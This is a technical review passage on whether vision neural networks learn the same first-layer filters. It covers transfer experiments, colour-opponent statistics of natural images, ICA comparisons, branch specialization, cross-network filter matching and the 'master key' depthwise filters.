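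Yosinski and colleagues defined features learned on task A as general with respect to task B to the extent that a network can use them for B. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network similar to AlexNet on each set. These base networks classified 62.5 per cent of validation images correctly.

They then copied the first *n* layers of a base network into a new one, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. In each new network, the copied layers were either *frozen*, meaning they could not change, or *fine-tuned*, meaning they continued to learn. As a control, they also copied layers from the network already trained on B, which repeated the procedure without changing the task. Yosinski and colleagues ran the experiment for every *n* from 1 to 7. The table compares the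 results with the base accuracy.

| Copied layers | *n* = 1 or 2 | *n* = 3 to 5 | *n* = 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B, frozen | Same | Lower, especially at 4 and 5 | Nearly the same |
| From B, fine-tuned | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| From A, frozen | Almost the same | Slightly lower at 3, much lower at 4 and 5 | Much lower |
| From A, fine-tuned | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The control makes it possible to split the loss from copying A's frozen layers into two parts. Writing acc for accuracy,

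$$\text{acc}(B)-\text{acc}(A_nB)=\big[\text{acc}(B)-\text{acc}(B_nB)\big]+\big[\text{acc}(B_nB)-\text{acc}(A_nB)\big]$$

Here *A*ₙ*B* has *n* frozen layers from A, and *B*ₙ*B* has *n* frozen layers from B. The first bracket is the performance lost by separating layers that had learned to work together, which the new upper layers could not fully recover. The second is the performance lost by using features learned for other classes. The first is larger when *n* is 3 to 5, and the second is larger when *n* is 6 or 7. When *n* is 1, both are close to zero.

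Fine-tuning layers from A raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 per cent over the base networks. Extra training time does not explain the gain, because the fine-tuned controls trained for just as long and did not show it.

Random halves of ImageNet are very similar. Each contains about six or seven kinds of cat, for example. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also separated 551 classes of mostly man-made things from 449 classes of mostly natural ones. When they copied seven layers between these sets and kept them frozen, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the random halves. Both sets consist of ordinary photographs, so the experiment cannot show how well the filters would work on images with very different statistics.

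Accuracy dropped quickly when one or two layers had frozen random weights, and was near chance with three or more. Learned first-layer filters were therefore useful in this network, since the later layers could not compensate for just any filters. Yosinski and colleagues cautioned that random filters might work much better with other layer sizes or starting weights.

### Why transfer does not establish identical filters

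Two networks with identical first layers would transfer perfectly at *n* = 1, but so could two networks whose first layers differ, because the seven layers trained again after the copy can adapt to many differences. In the simplest cases, the filters differ only in order or strength. If network A has the same filters as network B in a different order, the second layer only has to rearrange its weights. If A's filters are twice as strong, the second layer can halve its weights.

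The filters can also differ in shape, since two sets can span the same directions without sharing a filter, like the vertical–horizontal and diagonal pairs described earlier. Yosinski and colleagues measured whether A's first layer was good enough for B, but did not compare the two layers' filters.

Networks with different first-layer filters can reach similar accuracy, so accuracy reveals little about which filters a network has learned. Alekseev and Bobe trained two versions of AlexNet on ImageNet, one with an ordinary first layer and one whose first-layer filters had to follow the Gabor formula. In the Gabor version, training could change the parameters of each Gabor function but not its individual weights, which ruled out most of the patterns that an ordinary layer can learn. After 90 passes through the data, the ordinary network classified 56.7 per cent of the test images correctly and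 the Gabor version 56.0 per cent.

Yosinski and colleagues wrote that networks *tend* to learn first-layer filters resembling Gabor functions or colour blobs, but later descriptions sometimes make a stronger claim. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018), for example, introduces the transfer experiment by stating that first layers trained on images always converge to the same features. Showing that two networks have the same filters requires matching their units directly, which researchers began to do in 2015.

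## Why colour filters separate from edge filters

The striped filters in AlexNet's first layer are mostly grey and often fine, while its colour filters are mostly coarse. The architecture doesn't require this, because every filter has weights for red, green and blue and could learn fine stripes of orange and blue. The statistics of coloured light account for much of the separation, and the network's wiring affects how the filters are grouped.

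### Three correlated channels

Suppose that the red, green and blue values of a pixel each have a variance of 1 and that every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The covariance matrix and its eigenvalues are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.9\\0.9&1&0.9\\0.9&0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad d_1=1+2\times0.9=2.8,\quad d_2=d_3=1-0.9=0.1$$

The first principal component is the sum of the channels, (*R* + *G* + *B*)/√3, which measures brightness. It accounts for 2.8 of the total variance of 3, or 93 per cent. The other two components share the remaining 7 per cent. The weights in each add up to zero, so each measures a difference between colours, for example (*R* − *G*)/√2 and (*R* + *G* − 2*B*)/√6.

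Since *d*₂ and *d*₃ are equal, any rotation of these two comparisons works equally well. Unequal correlations determine the rotation. If the first two channels have a correlation of 0.98, as two sensors with similar sensitivities might, the three variances become 2.85, 0.13 and 0.02. The second component then has weights of 0.40, 0.40 and −0.82, and the third is the difference between the two similar channels.

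If all colour channels are positively correlated, the first principal component has only positive weights, and any direction at right angles to it must have both positive and negative weights. Principal component analysis will therefore find opponent axes for almost any set of overlapping colour sensors.

### Cone responses to natural scenes

Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998), in *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*, measured these correlations in 12 scenes of foliage from Maryland and Queensland. They photographed each scene at 43 wavelengths and calculated how strongly the long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones of the human eye (L, M and S) would respond at each of 196,608 pixels. They then took the logarithms of these responses and subtracted each image's average.

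The principal components had weights very close to whole-number ratios. The table also includes the result of a control calculation in which the light varied randomly and independently at each wavelength. The two columns of standard deviations use different scales, so only ratios within a column are meaningful.

| Axis | Weights on L, M, S | Standard deviation, scenes | Share of variance, scenes | Standard deviation, random spectra |
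|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1, 1, 1 | 0.353 | 95.8% | 1.10 |
| Blue–yellow | 1, 1, −2 | 0.0732 | 4.1% | 0.965 |
| Red–green | 1, −1, 0 | 0.00745 | 0.04% | 0.0218 |

Random spectra gave roughly the same three axes, so the overlap between the cones' sensitivities is enough to produce them. But brightness dominated only in real scenes, where it varied almost five times as much as blue–yellow. With random spectra, it varied only slightly more than blue–yellow.

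Ruderman and colleagues repeated the analysis on patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which have 27 values each. Nearly every component was a spatial pattern in only one of the three colour directions, although the analysis allowed any mixture of colours and shapes. The same nine patterns, from coarse to fine, occurred in each direction. Brightness at one pixel was uncorrelated with blue–yellow or red–green at that pixel or its neighbours.

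### Why colour filters are coarse

Natural scenes contain fine colour detail, but it is faint because colour contrast is low at every scale. The measurements don't support the idea that colour filters separate from edge filters because colour changes only gradually. In the 3 by 3 patches, variance fell more steeply from coarse to fine patterns for brightness than for colour, a difference that Ruderman and colleagues suspected came from the camera's optics.

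Faintness is enough to make colour filters coarse if anything suppresses weak signals. In the simplified retinal filter described earlier, gain peaks at the spatial frequency where signal and noise have equal power. If a colour channel *c* has power *k*ᶜ/*f*² and all channels have the same noise *n*, the peak is at

$$f_c=\sqrt{\frac{k_c}{n}}$$

The peak frequency is proportional to the channel's standard deviation. With the values in the table, the brightness filter's peak frequency would be 4.8 times the blue–yellow filter's and 47 times the red–green filter's. The real ratios should be smaller, because brightness falls off faster than this calculation assumes, but the order would be the same.

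Hoyer and Hyvärinen's 2000 ICA study of colour images shows the effect of such a cut-off. They took 50,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from 20 colour photographs and reduced each patch's 432 values to the 160 strongest principal components. This step discarded mostly fine blue–yellow patterns and medium to fine red–green ones. ICA then produced Gabor-like functions, most of them colourless. A few were blue–yellow or red–green, and these were also oriented but had much lower spatial frequencies. Three more functions represented the average colour of the patch.

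Keeping more components increased the share of colour functions, but brightness functions still made up over 60 per cent with 250 components. The proportion of colour filters therefore depends partly on how much weak signal the preprocessing lets through, and is not a fixed property of natural images.

In *Chromatic structure of natural scenes*, Wachtler, Lee and Sejnowski (2001) applied ICA to 7 by 7 pixel patches of cone responses from eight scenes around Bristol, keeping all 147 dimensions. Colourless functions again tended to contribute most to the image. Many of the colour functions that contributed less were highly localised and still mostly oriented. ICA can therefore find small colour functions when no earlier step has removed them.

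Their opponent axes also differed from the principal components. The blue–yellow functions followed the expected axis, but the others had tilted axes, such as blue against orange, and none was a pure L-versus-M contrast. In natural images the red–green and S-cone signals are somewhat correlated, and ICA, unlike principal component analysis, can use axes that are not perpendicular. Wachtler and colleagues estimated that ICA needed 1.73 bits per pixel and principal components 4.46. That gap looks too large given the small advantage that Eichhorn and colleagues later measured on colour patches.

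### Why brightness and colour rarely share a filter

Low contrast explains why colour filters are coarse, but a coarse filter could still respond to a brightness edge and a colour edge together. Two signals can be uncorrelated and still tend to change at the same places. Ruderman and colleagues point out that object borders produce large changes in all three channels, but in unpredictable directions, so the brighter side may be bluer or yellower.

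The example with two sparse sources can be adapted to this case. Let *s*₁ be a whitened brightness edge and *s*₂ a whitened colour edge. Each has the same distribution as in that example, and their signs are unrelated. Let *q* be the fraction of brightness edges that coincide with a colour edge. A filter that mixes the two at an angle θ has excess kurtosis

$$\kappa(\theta)=7+(60q-20)\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$$

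If brightness and colour edges occur independently, *q* is 0.1 and an equal mixture has a kurtosis of 3.5, as before. If they always coincide, *q* is 1 and the mixture has a kurtosis of 17, compared with 7 for the separate filters. The kurtoses are equal at *q* = 1/3, so separate filters are sparser only if fewer than a third of brightness edges are also colour edges.

Shadows and shading make a low value plausible. In the foliage scenes, leaves of the same colour faced the sun at different angles, and many changes in brightness came from the illumination rather than the surfaces. But the balance could differ between scenes and between filters. Hoyer and Hyvärinen could assign every function to brightness, blue–yellow or red–green, whereas most of the stronger colour functions that Wachtler and colleagues found ran from light blue to dark yellow, which combines brightness with blue–yellow.

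### Filters are more colourful than basis functions

Both of these studies displayed basis functions, but a network's first-layer weights are filters, and the difference is especially large for colour. When Wachtler and colleagues applied ICA to single pixels, all three basis functions had only positive weights on L, M and S. Inverting the matrix of their published values gives the filters:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.32&0.38&0.57\\0.29&0.53&0.46\\0.66&0.33&0.26\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=A^{-1}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-1.4&2.0\\-3.6&4.7&-0.3\\4.1&-2.3&-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

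The columns of *A* are three ordinary, unsaturated colours. Every row of *W* is colour-opponent, because a filter can isolate one of these similar colours only by subtracting the others.

Caywood, Willmore and Tolhurst (2004), in *Independent components of color natural scenes resemble V1 neurons*, found the same difference in 12 by 12 patches. Uniform changes in brightness were the best stimulus for 73 per cent of the basis functions but for less than 1 per cent of the filters. A classifier's first layer should therefore look more colourful than a picture of ICA basis functions, even if the classifier and ICA have learned the same code.

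### What happens in a classifier

AlexNet discards no principal components before training, so it needs some other reason to neglect faint colour detail. Gradient descent supplies one. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to a filter's response. The gradient along principal component **e**ₖ is then limited by that component's variance *d*ₖ:

$$\big|E[\delta\,(\mathbf e_k\cdot\mathbf p)]\big|\le\sqrt{E[\delta^2]}\,\sqrt{d_k}$$

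For the same δ, the maximum gradient for a colour pattern with 1/25 of the variance of a brightness pattern is a fifth as large. This lower limit slows the growth of fine colour weights but doesn't rule them out, because it doesn't account for how useful each pattern is for the task. If blue–yellow information separates two classes and brightness doesn't, the colour weights can still grow faster.

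AlexNet is a more complicated case because its first two layers were divided between two processors. Each processor had 48 first-layer filters, and its second-layer units received input only from those filters. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that in every run, whatever the random starting weights, one processor's filters became mostly colourless and the other's mostly coloured, although which processor had the coloured filters could vary.

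All 96 filters receive the same pixels, so the images alone cannot determine which processor a filter belongs on. Placement matters because second-layer units can combine only filters on the same processor. Suppose there are 48 edge filters and 48 colour filters. If each processor has half of each kind, second-layer units can combine 1,104 pairs of the same kind and 1,152 pairs of one edge and one colour filter. If the kinds are on separate processors, there are 2,256 pairs of the same kind and no mixed pairs. Separating them helps if combining edges with edges and colours with colours is more useful at that depth than combining edges with colours.

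Chelsea Voss and colleagues examined this division in *Branch Specialization* (*Distill*, 2021). A branch is a sequence of layers that temporarily cannot access what parallel layers compute. According to a summary in the newsletter *Dynamically Typed*, they hypothesized that a positive feedback loop during training causes the division. Early layers in a branch benefit from learning features that its later layers use, and the later layers come to rely on the features already there. A small random imbalance between the branches could then grow into a complete division.

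The same summary also reports that all 30 curve-related features in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 are in just one of the layer's four branches. This example is harder to interpret than AlexNet's. AlexNet's two halves had the same design, but InceptionV1's branches use windows of different sizes, and curves may suit one size best. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) gives examples of specialised branches in later layers of InceptionV1.

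Most of this evidence comes from people sorting features by eye. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, describe the earlier observations as qualitative and analyse how gradient descent produces the specialization. Branching explains only how the filters are grouped. Networks with an undivided first layer also learn both edge and colour filters, so learning both kinds doesn't require two processors.

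### A narrow layer moves opponency

In the primate visual system, opponent cells with round receptive fields come before the oriented cells of V1, whereas AlexNet has both kinds of filter in its first layer. One possible reason is that the optic nerve is a bottleneck, and AlexNet has no counterpart to it.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this idea in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (2019). They trained networks to classify small grey images and varied the number of channels in the second layer, which represented the retina's output. When this layer was narrow, its units developed centre-surround receptive fields, and oriented ones appeared in the next layer. When it was wide, its units already had oriented receptive fields.

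In 2020, Harris, Mihai and Hare extended the experiment to colour images in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*. They showed gratings and colours to trained networks, as a physiologist would to an animal, and classified each unit by its responses. In networks with a narrow second layer, almost all units in that layer were opponent in both space and colour, while units in the next layer became non-opponent. Deep networks with a tight bottleneck used a simple opponent code at the bottleneck, while shallower networks without a bottleneck learned a more complicated, nonlinear colour code.

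The training images were the same whether the layer was narrow or wide, so image statistics alone cannot determine the depth at which opponent and oriented units appear. However, these experiments used small images and small networks, and a bottleneck is only one of many differences between a retina and the first layers of a classifier.

### Mismatches with primate colour cells

The closest comparison with cortex used ICA filters rather than filters from classifiers. Caywood and colleagues compared 432 filters, trained on cone responses to 25 scenes, with published colour preferences of 96 macaque V1 cells. At first the two sets looked quite different, with too many filters that preferred pure colour. The match improved a great deal after the researchers removed 124 filters as probable artefacts, added noise like that of real neurons, and copied the physiologists' procedure of finding a cell's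 best grating in grey before testing colours.

The filters still differed from the cells in some ways. Some of the blue–yellow filters were shifted towards magenta, and no filters matched a set of non-oriented cells with colour preferences between the two main axes. Only one filter counted as non-oriented by the physiologists' strict criterion. In the filters that compared L-cone with M-cone input, the S-cone input usually had the opposite sign to the M-cone input, whereas in most cells in another study it had the same sign.

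Filters trained on a digital camera's red, green and blue values also clustered around different colours from filters trained on cone responses, even after conversion to the same colour space. AlexNet receives camera values, so the exact hues of its opponent filters are poor evidence about primate vision.

A more basic objection is that the filters and AlexNet receive different input from an eye, which has only one cone at each point on the retina, not three. *Spatio-chromatic ICA of a Mosaiced Color Image* reports that ICA is unsuitable for extracting spatial information from images with only one colour measurement per pixel, and argues that the supposed link between image statistics and the visual system fails under this condition.

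Image compression could also contribute to the separation in trained networks. Caywood and colleagues found that compressing their photographs as JPEGs added blue–yellow and red–green checkerboards to the ICA filters. JPEG encodes brightness and colour separately and often stores colour at a lower resolution. ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs, so some fine colour detail is missing before training begins. Training the same classifier on uncompressed photographs would show how much compression contributes to its coarse colour filters.

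## How far the same filters recur across networks, 2015 to 2026

In 2020, researchers who catalogued the early layers of InceptionV1 wrote that the first layer of every vision model they had looked at consisted mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. They also noticed that the Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so two rectified units together preserve both the positive and negative values of the dot product.

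Most of InceptionV1's first-layer units are Gabor-like edge filters or colour filters, but the researchers called them "messy" compared with those of other models. They suspected that the training signal had barely reached the early layers, because InceptionV1 predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but they said they had no way of knowing.

Their statement is about kinds of filter, sorted by eye. Two networks could both satisfy it without having a single filter in common. A stricter claim has to say what agrees: the single filters, the directions they span, or their statistics. A useful statistic is the average product of each filter with itself,

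$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf w_i\mathbf w_i^{\top}$$

which is the covariance matrix of the weights if their mean is zero. If every filter in one network has an exact copy in another, the two networks have the same Σ, and if they have the same Σ, their filters span the same directions. Neither implication works in reverse. Let **v** and **h** be the small vertical and horizontal filters from the beginning, and let (**v** + **h**)/√2 and (**v** − **h**)/√2 be the diagonal pair. The cross terms cancel:

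$$\tfrac12(\mathbf v+\mathbf h)(\mathbf v+\mathbf h)^{\top}+\tfrac12(\mathbf v-\mathbf h)(\mathbf v-\mathbf h)^{\top}=\mathbf v\mathbf v^{\top}+\mathbf h\mathbf h^{\top}$$

So the two pairs also have identical statistics, though they share no filters. Doubling the strength of **v** would change Σ but not the span.

### Matching single filters

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. They used AlexNet's design without its split across two processors, so the split could not cause any grouping of filters. The networks correctly classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images.

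To compare two networks, Li and colleagues recorded every unit's activation at all positions in the validation images. They then calculated the correlation between each unit *i* in one network and each unit *j* in the same layer of the other:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{E[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\nu_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\tau_j}$$

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the activations, μᵢ and νⱼ their means, and σᵢ and τⱼ their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations makes a filter and a copy of it with twice the strength count as identical.

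Li and colleagues paired units across networks in two ways. One method matched each unit with its most correlated partner, even if several units shared that partner. The other matched units one-to-one to maximise the total correlation. For most of the 96 first-layer units, and especially the well-matched ones, both methods chose the same partner. The best pairs had correlations near 1, but the correlations fell to about 0.3 for the units that were hardest to match. They concluded that networks learn some filters reliably, while other filters are rare and appear in one network but not another. On average, units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth convolutional layer.

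Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, changed only one of the eight best first-layer pairs.

Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may have different numbers of units for the same kind of pattern. For example, if one network has 60 edge filters and 36 colour filters and the other has 56 and 40, a one-to-one assignment must pair at least four edge filters with colour filters, even if every filter closely resembles one in the other network.

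The correlations also depend on the images, so they are not a direct measure of how similar the weights are. Before rectification, filters **w** and **v** have responses with the correlation

$$r=\frac{\mathbf w^{\top}C\,\mathbf v}{\sqrt{(\mathbf w^{\top}C\,\mathbf w)(\mathbf v^{\top}C\,\mathbf v)}}$$

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the patches. Take the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9. The filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their responses correlate at 0.9 because the pixels do. The filters (1, −1) and (1, −0.6) look nearly alike, with a cosine of 0.97 between them, but their responses correlate at only 0.68. The second filter still responds a little to overall brightness, which varies far more than contrast between neighbours.

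Small displacements can also lower the correlation between similar filters. If two filters have the same stripes but differ in phase by Δφ, their responses to a grating of matching wavelength correlate at cos Δφ. Shifting the stripes by one pixel reduces the correlation to zero when the wavelength is 4 pixels, because the phase changes by 90 degrees, but only to 0.92 when the wavelength is 16 pixels. The procedure compares units at the same position, so it could treat two fine-striped filters as unrelated even if one is a copy of the other shifted by a pixel. A correlation of 0.3 may therefore understate how alike some of the poorly matched units are.

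The opposite error is also possible, because filters can match fairly well without having learned anything. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) matched units one to one between residual networks, a later design in which shortcuts carry activations past some layers. They trained networks up to 32 times wider than the standard version on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Infinitely wide networks should in theory match perfectly, because they contain every possible starting unit, but the average match hardly changed with width. For all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones.

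These scores are averages over all layers, so they don't contradict the good first-layer matches that Li and colleagues found. They do show that a score means little without an untrained baseline. A first layer's baseline could be high partly because most random filters respond strongly to the overall brightness of a patch, which makes their responses correlate.

### Shared directions

AlexNet's 96 filters can span at most 96 of the 363 dimensions of a colour patch, so two such networks could cover different directions. If their filters spanned random 96-dimensional subspaces, a direction in one subspace would keep on average 96/363, or 26 per cent, of its squared length when projected onto the other. Much higher overlap between trained networks would be evidence that their filters span similar subspaces.

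Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a few units in another. They concluded that small groups of units in different networks span similar low-dimensional spaces, although the individual units differ. This conclusion describes the networks in general. In the first layer, more of the individual units already match.

If only the span mattered, a network would work equally well with any mixture of its filters that preserves the span. This is true of a linear network. If the first layer computes *W***p** and the next multiplies the result by *V*, one can rotate the first layer's outputs with an orthogonal matrix *O* and undo the rotation in the next layer:

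$$(VO^{\top})(OW)\,\mathbf p=VW\,\mathbf p$$

The cancellation fails when there is a nonlinearity between the layers, because rectifying the rotated outputs discards different information from rectifying the original ones. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small convolutional network that had reached 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They applied a random rotation to a layer's outputs before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained the later ones. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell significantly, though it fell less when the rotation was applied to one of the first few layers.

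So the individual axes matter, but different training runs can learn different axes and perform equally well. Two sets of filters can span the same space without being interchangeable, and comparing only their spans misses a difference that affects the network.

### Shared statistics

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared the statistics of the weights instead of pairing up units. They trained VGG-11, a classifier with eight convolutional layers, and treated each unit as a stack of spatial filters, one per input channel. They then pooled all the spatial filters in a layer and computed the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix between weights at different positions. For 7 by 7 pixel filters, the covariance matrix is 49 by 49.

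From the second layer onwards, the leading eigenvectors were nearly the same in every layer. The patterns also visibly matched between networks with 5 by 5 and 3 by 3 filters, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They grew slightly larger with depth, and neighbouring patterns sometimes swapped order when their variances were similar. Layers differed mostly in how much of the variance each pattern accounted for.

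The first layer behaved differently, and Guth and Ménard display its eigenvectors separately. The regularity they discovered therefore holds in layers whose filters nobody had thought of as universal, but not in the first layer, which is famous for its recurring filters. Filters that act on colours have different spatial statistics from filters that act on the outputs of other units, but this doesn't mean that first layers differ from one network to another.

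Shared eigenvectors are also easier to obtain than shared filters. Suppose a collection of grey 3 by 3 filters contains every pattern as often as its mirror images and quarter turns. Whatever the filters look like, two of the nine eigenvectors can then always be taken as

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&-1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

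Of the other seven, four form two pairs, each consisting of a left–right contrast and the same pattern turned by 90 degrees. The remaining three look the same after any of these turns or reflections. Choosing nine perpendicular directions freely would take 36 numbers, but this symmetry leaves only four to determine. Photographs have roughly this symmetry, except that up differs from down and horizontal and vertical edges are more common than others. Guth and Ménard cite work that derives parts of a network's weights from symmetries of the data.

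Guth and Ménard used the shared patterns to build networks with only ten fixed spatial filters, the five leading eigenvectors and their negatives. The networks learned how to combine the channels and recovered most of the original performance. With the filters fixed, the learned channel combinations also had similar leading eigenvectors across datasets, though this similarity faded towards the final layers.

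Another way to compare statistics is the energy profile, which measures how strongly a whole set of filters responds to each principal component of the patches.

### Eight "master key filters"

Some newer networks use *depthwise* convolutions, which apply one spatial filter to each input channel, and then mix the channels at each position in a separate step. With 96 channels and 7 by 7 filters, an ordinary layer needs 49 × 96 × 96 = 451,584 weights, whereas the two steps together need 49 × 96 + 96 × 96 = 13,920. Because each channel has only one spatial filter, the filters are easy to collect and compare.

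Babaiee and colleagues grouped millions of trained depthwise filters by similarity and found only a few clusters, which resemble Gaussian functions and their derivatives. The same clusters appeared across network depths, architectures and training datasets. The researchers proposed that depthwise filters tend towards a universal set, which they called the "master key filters".

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes how the set of filter shapes was reduced to eight. An autoencoder compressed each 7 by 7 filter to a single number, and sampling values of that number produced candidate shapes. The researchers replaced every depthwise filter in the classifier ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the closest candidate, adjusted in strength and offset. They then removed the least important candidates one at a time, and accuracy stayed stable until eight were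 left.

Some of the eight filters are more common than others. The counts in the table come from an experiment that assigned each of the network's 6,624 depthwise filters to its nearest type.

| Type | Shape | Number of filters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Fine first derivative, displaced by about half a pixel up, down, left or right | 674 | 10% |
| 5 and 6 | Coarser, centred first derivative, horizontal or vertical | 859 | 13% |
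| 7 | Sharpening: a central peak with a surround of opposite sign | 915 | 14% |
| 8 | Gaussian blob | 4,176 | 63% |

Fewer than a quarter of the filters detect edges, and almost two thirds only blur. The depthwise filters also never act on pixels, because an initial layer first divides the image into small patches and turns them into 96 channels. They are evidence that spatial filters recur in these networks after the first layer.

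Lindeberg and colleagues modelled the eight shapes using small difference operators and Gaussian functions adapted to a pixel grid. They tried six ways of choosing the Gaussians' widths. When they put the resulting filters into a trained network without further training, accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 61.0 to 65.7 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent for the original network. The modelled filters therefore miss details that the rest of the network had been trained to use.

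Training the other weights with the spatial filters fixed closed nearly all of the gap. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Depthwise filters | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned freely | 82.79 ± 0.09% |
| Eight master key filters, fixed | 82.70 ± 0.02% |
| Eight Gaussian models, fixed | 82.55 ± 0.03% |
| Eight Gaussian models, widths learned | 82.61 ± 0.06% |

The other weights in these networks came from a pretrained network, and a fully trained network determined which of the eight filters each channel received. As with the Gabor version of AlexNet, similar accuracy doesn't show that a network free to learn its own filters would arrive at exactly these shapes. The fitted widths are also uncertain. For one of the displaced derivatives, the estimated width along one axis ranged from 0 to 0.46 pixels depending on the fitting method.

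### How Gaussian derivatives differ from Gabor functions

The first derivative of a Gaussian in the horizontal direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}=-\frac{x}{\sigma^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

It has one positive lobe and one negative lobe, and a single number, σ, sets both its size and its preferred frequency. A Gabor function has a separate wavelength λ, so it can have any number of stripes under the same envelope. The derivative responds most strongly to gratings with a frequency of 1/(2πσ). In Ringach's measure of width in cycles, that gives

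$$n_x=\frac{\sigma}{\lambda}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\approx0.16$$

The first derivative of a Gaussian has a bandwidth of about 2.6 octaves, compared with 1.1 octaves for a Gabor function with *n*ₓ = 0.5. First derivatives can therefore approximate AlexNet's simplest edge filters but not its finely striped ones.

The derivatives also need fewer orientations. A derivative in any direction φ is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical ones:

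$$\partial_\varphi=\cos\varphi\;\partial_x+\sin\varphi\;\partial_y$$

Two filters are enough to measure a slope at any angle, which may explain why the master key filters keep to the horizontal and vertical axes while AlexNet's stripes run at many angles. Averaging the left and right versions of a displaced derivative gives a centred derivative, and subtracting one from the other gives a second derivative, which responds to lines. Lindeberg and colleagues caution that these combinations describe the filters only as a population, because different filters in a depthwise network act on different channels and the network never adds them together on the same input.

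Judged by their number of stripes, the recurring depthwise filters are less varied and coarser than AlexNet's well-known first-layer filters.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and applies the same linear filters to each one. This step, the patch embedding, counts as a first layer here, but the patches don't overlap. Localised filters therefore require more units in a transformer than in a convolutional network. To cover a 16-pixel patch at AlexNet's spacing of four pixels, a transformer would need 16 shifted copies of each filter, or 1,536 units to reproduce AlexNet's 96.

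It is hard to tell from published pictures whether vision transformers learn Gabor-like filters. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) follows the original vision transformer paper in showing the first 16 principal components of the filters instead of the filters themselves. It compares training on ImageNet with DeiT III, which uses class labels, and with DINOv2, which doesn't. By eye, the components show more high-frequency patterns after DINOv2 and clearer patterns after DeiT III. Nordström and colleagues report this both for ordinary transformers and for their own version, whose filters have to respect rotations and reflections of the patch.

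The difference is evidence against identical statistics, because the images were the same and only the training method changed. We can learn little from it about single filters. If a layer had the same small Gabor filter at every position in the patch, the covariance of its weights would depend only on the distance and direction between two pixels. Away from the edges, its principal components would then be gratings that fill the patch, for the same reason as in photographs. A layer made of gratings could have exactly the same components, so a picture of the principal components cannot show whether a transformer's filters are localised, which is half of what "Gabor-like" means.

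### Very small filters

Many convolutional networks, including the standard VGG designs, use 3 by 3 filters in the first layer. The usual tests for Gabor-like filters are weak at that size. The Gabor formula has five parameters, and fitting it adds two for position and one for strength, for a total of eight. A grey 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights, so a good fit would be unsurprising for almost any pattern. A good fit is informative for an 11 by 11 filter, which has 121 weights.

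Comparing spans doesn't help either. A 3 by 3 colour filter has 27 weights and VGG's first layer has 64 filters, so unless the filters are unusually redundant, they span the whole weight space whether or not the network is trained. Single filters and covariances can still be compared, but the agreement Guth and Ménard found between 3 by 3 filters and larger ones holds only from the second layer onwards. For first layers with 3 by 3 filters, hardly any evidence supports universal Gabor filters over a much weaker claim, such as that the filters respond to local differences in brightness and colour.

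### An exception on CIFAR-10

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) describes first layers without Gabor-like filters. He trained small networks with three convolutional layers on 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, using ordinary gradient descent (backpropagation) and three alternatives meant to be more biologically plausible. With every method, the first-layer filters looked like patches of opposing colours rather than oriented stripes. Networks trained with backpropagation reached 75 per cent accuracy on new images.

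He also measured peakedness, the highest value in a filter's frequency spectrum divided by the average value. A perfect grating scores high and a single bright pixel scores 1. The filters scored 1.99 ± 0.52 after backpropagation and 1.73 ± 0.45 without training. The difference is about half a standard deviation, so by this measure backpropagation made the filters only slightly more regular. Filters trained with the three alternative learning rules scored between 1.73 and 1.82.

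Peakedness is a rough measure, as Leutenegger acknowledges. A patch of uniform colour also scores high unless one leaves out zero frequency, so a high value wouldn't prove that a filter is striped. The colour patches are also weak evidence of learning, because he describes the untrained filters in the same way. If the red, green and blue weights are random and independent, they have mixed signs at three quarters of the pixels by chance, so a random filter looks colour-opponent over most of its area.

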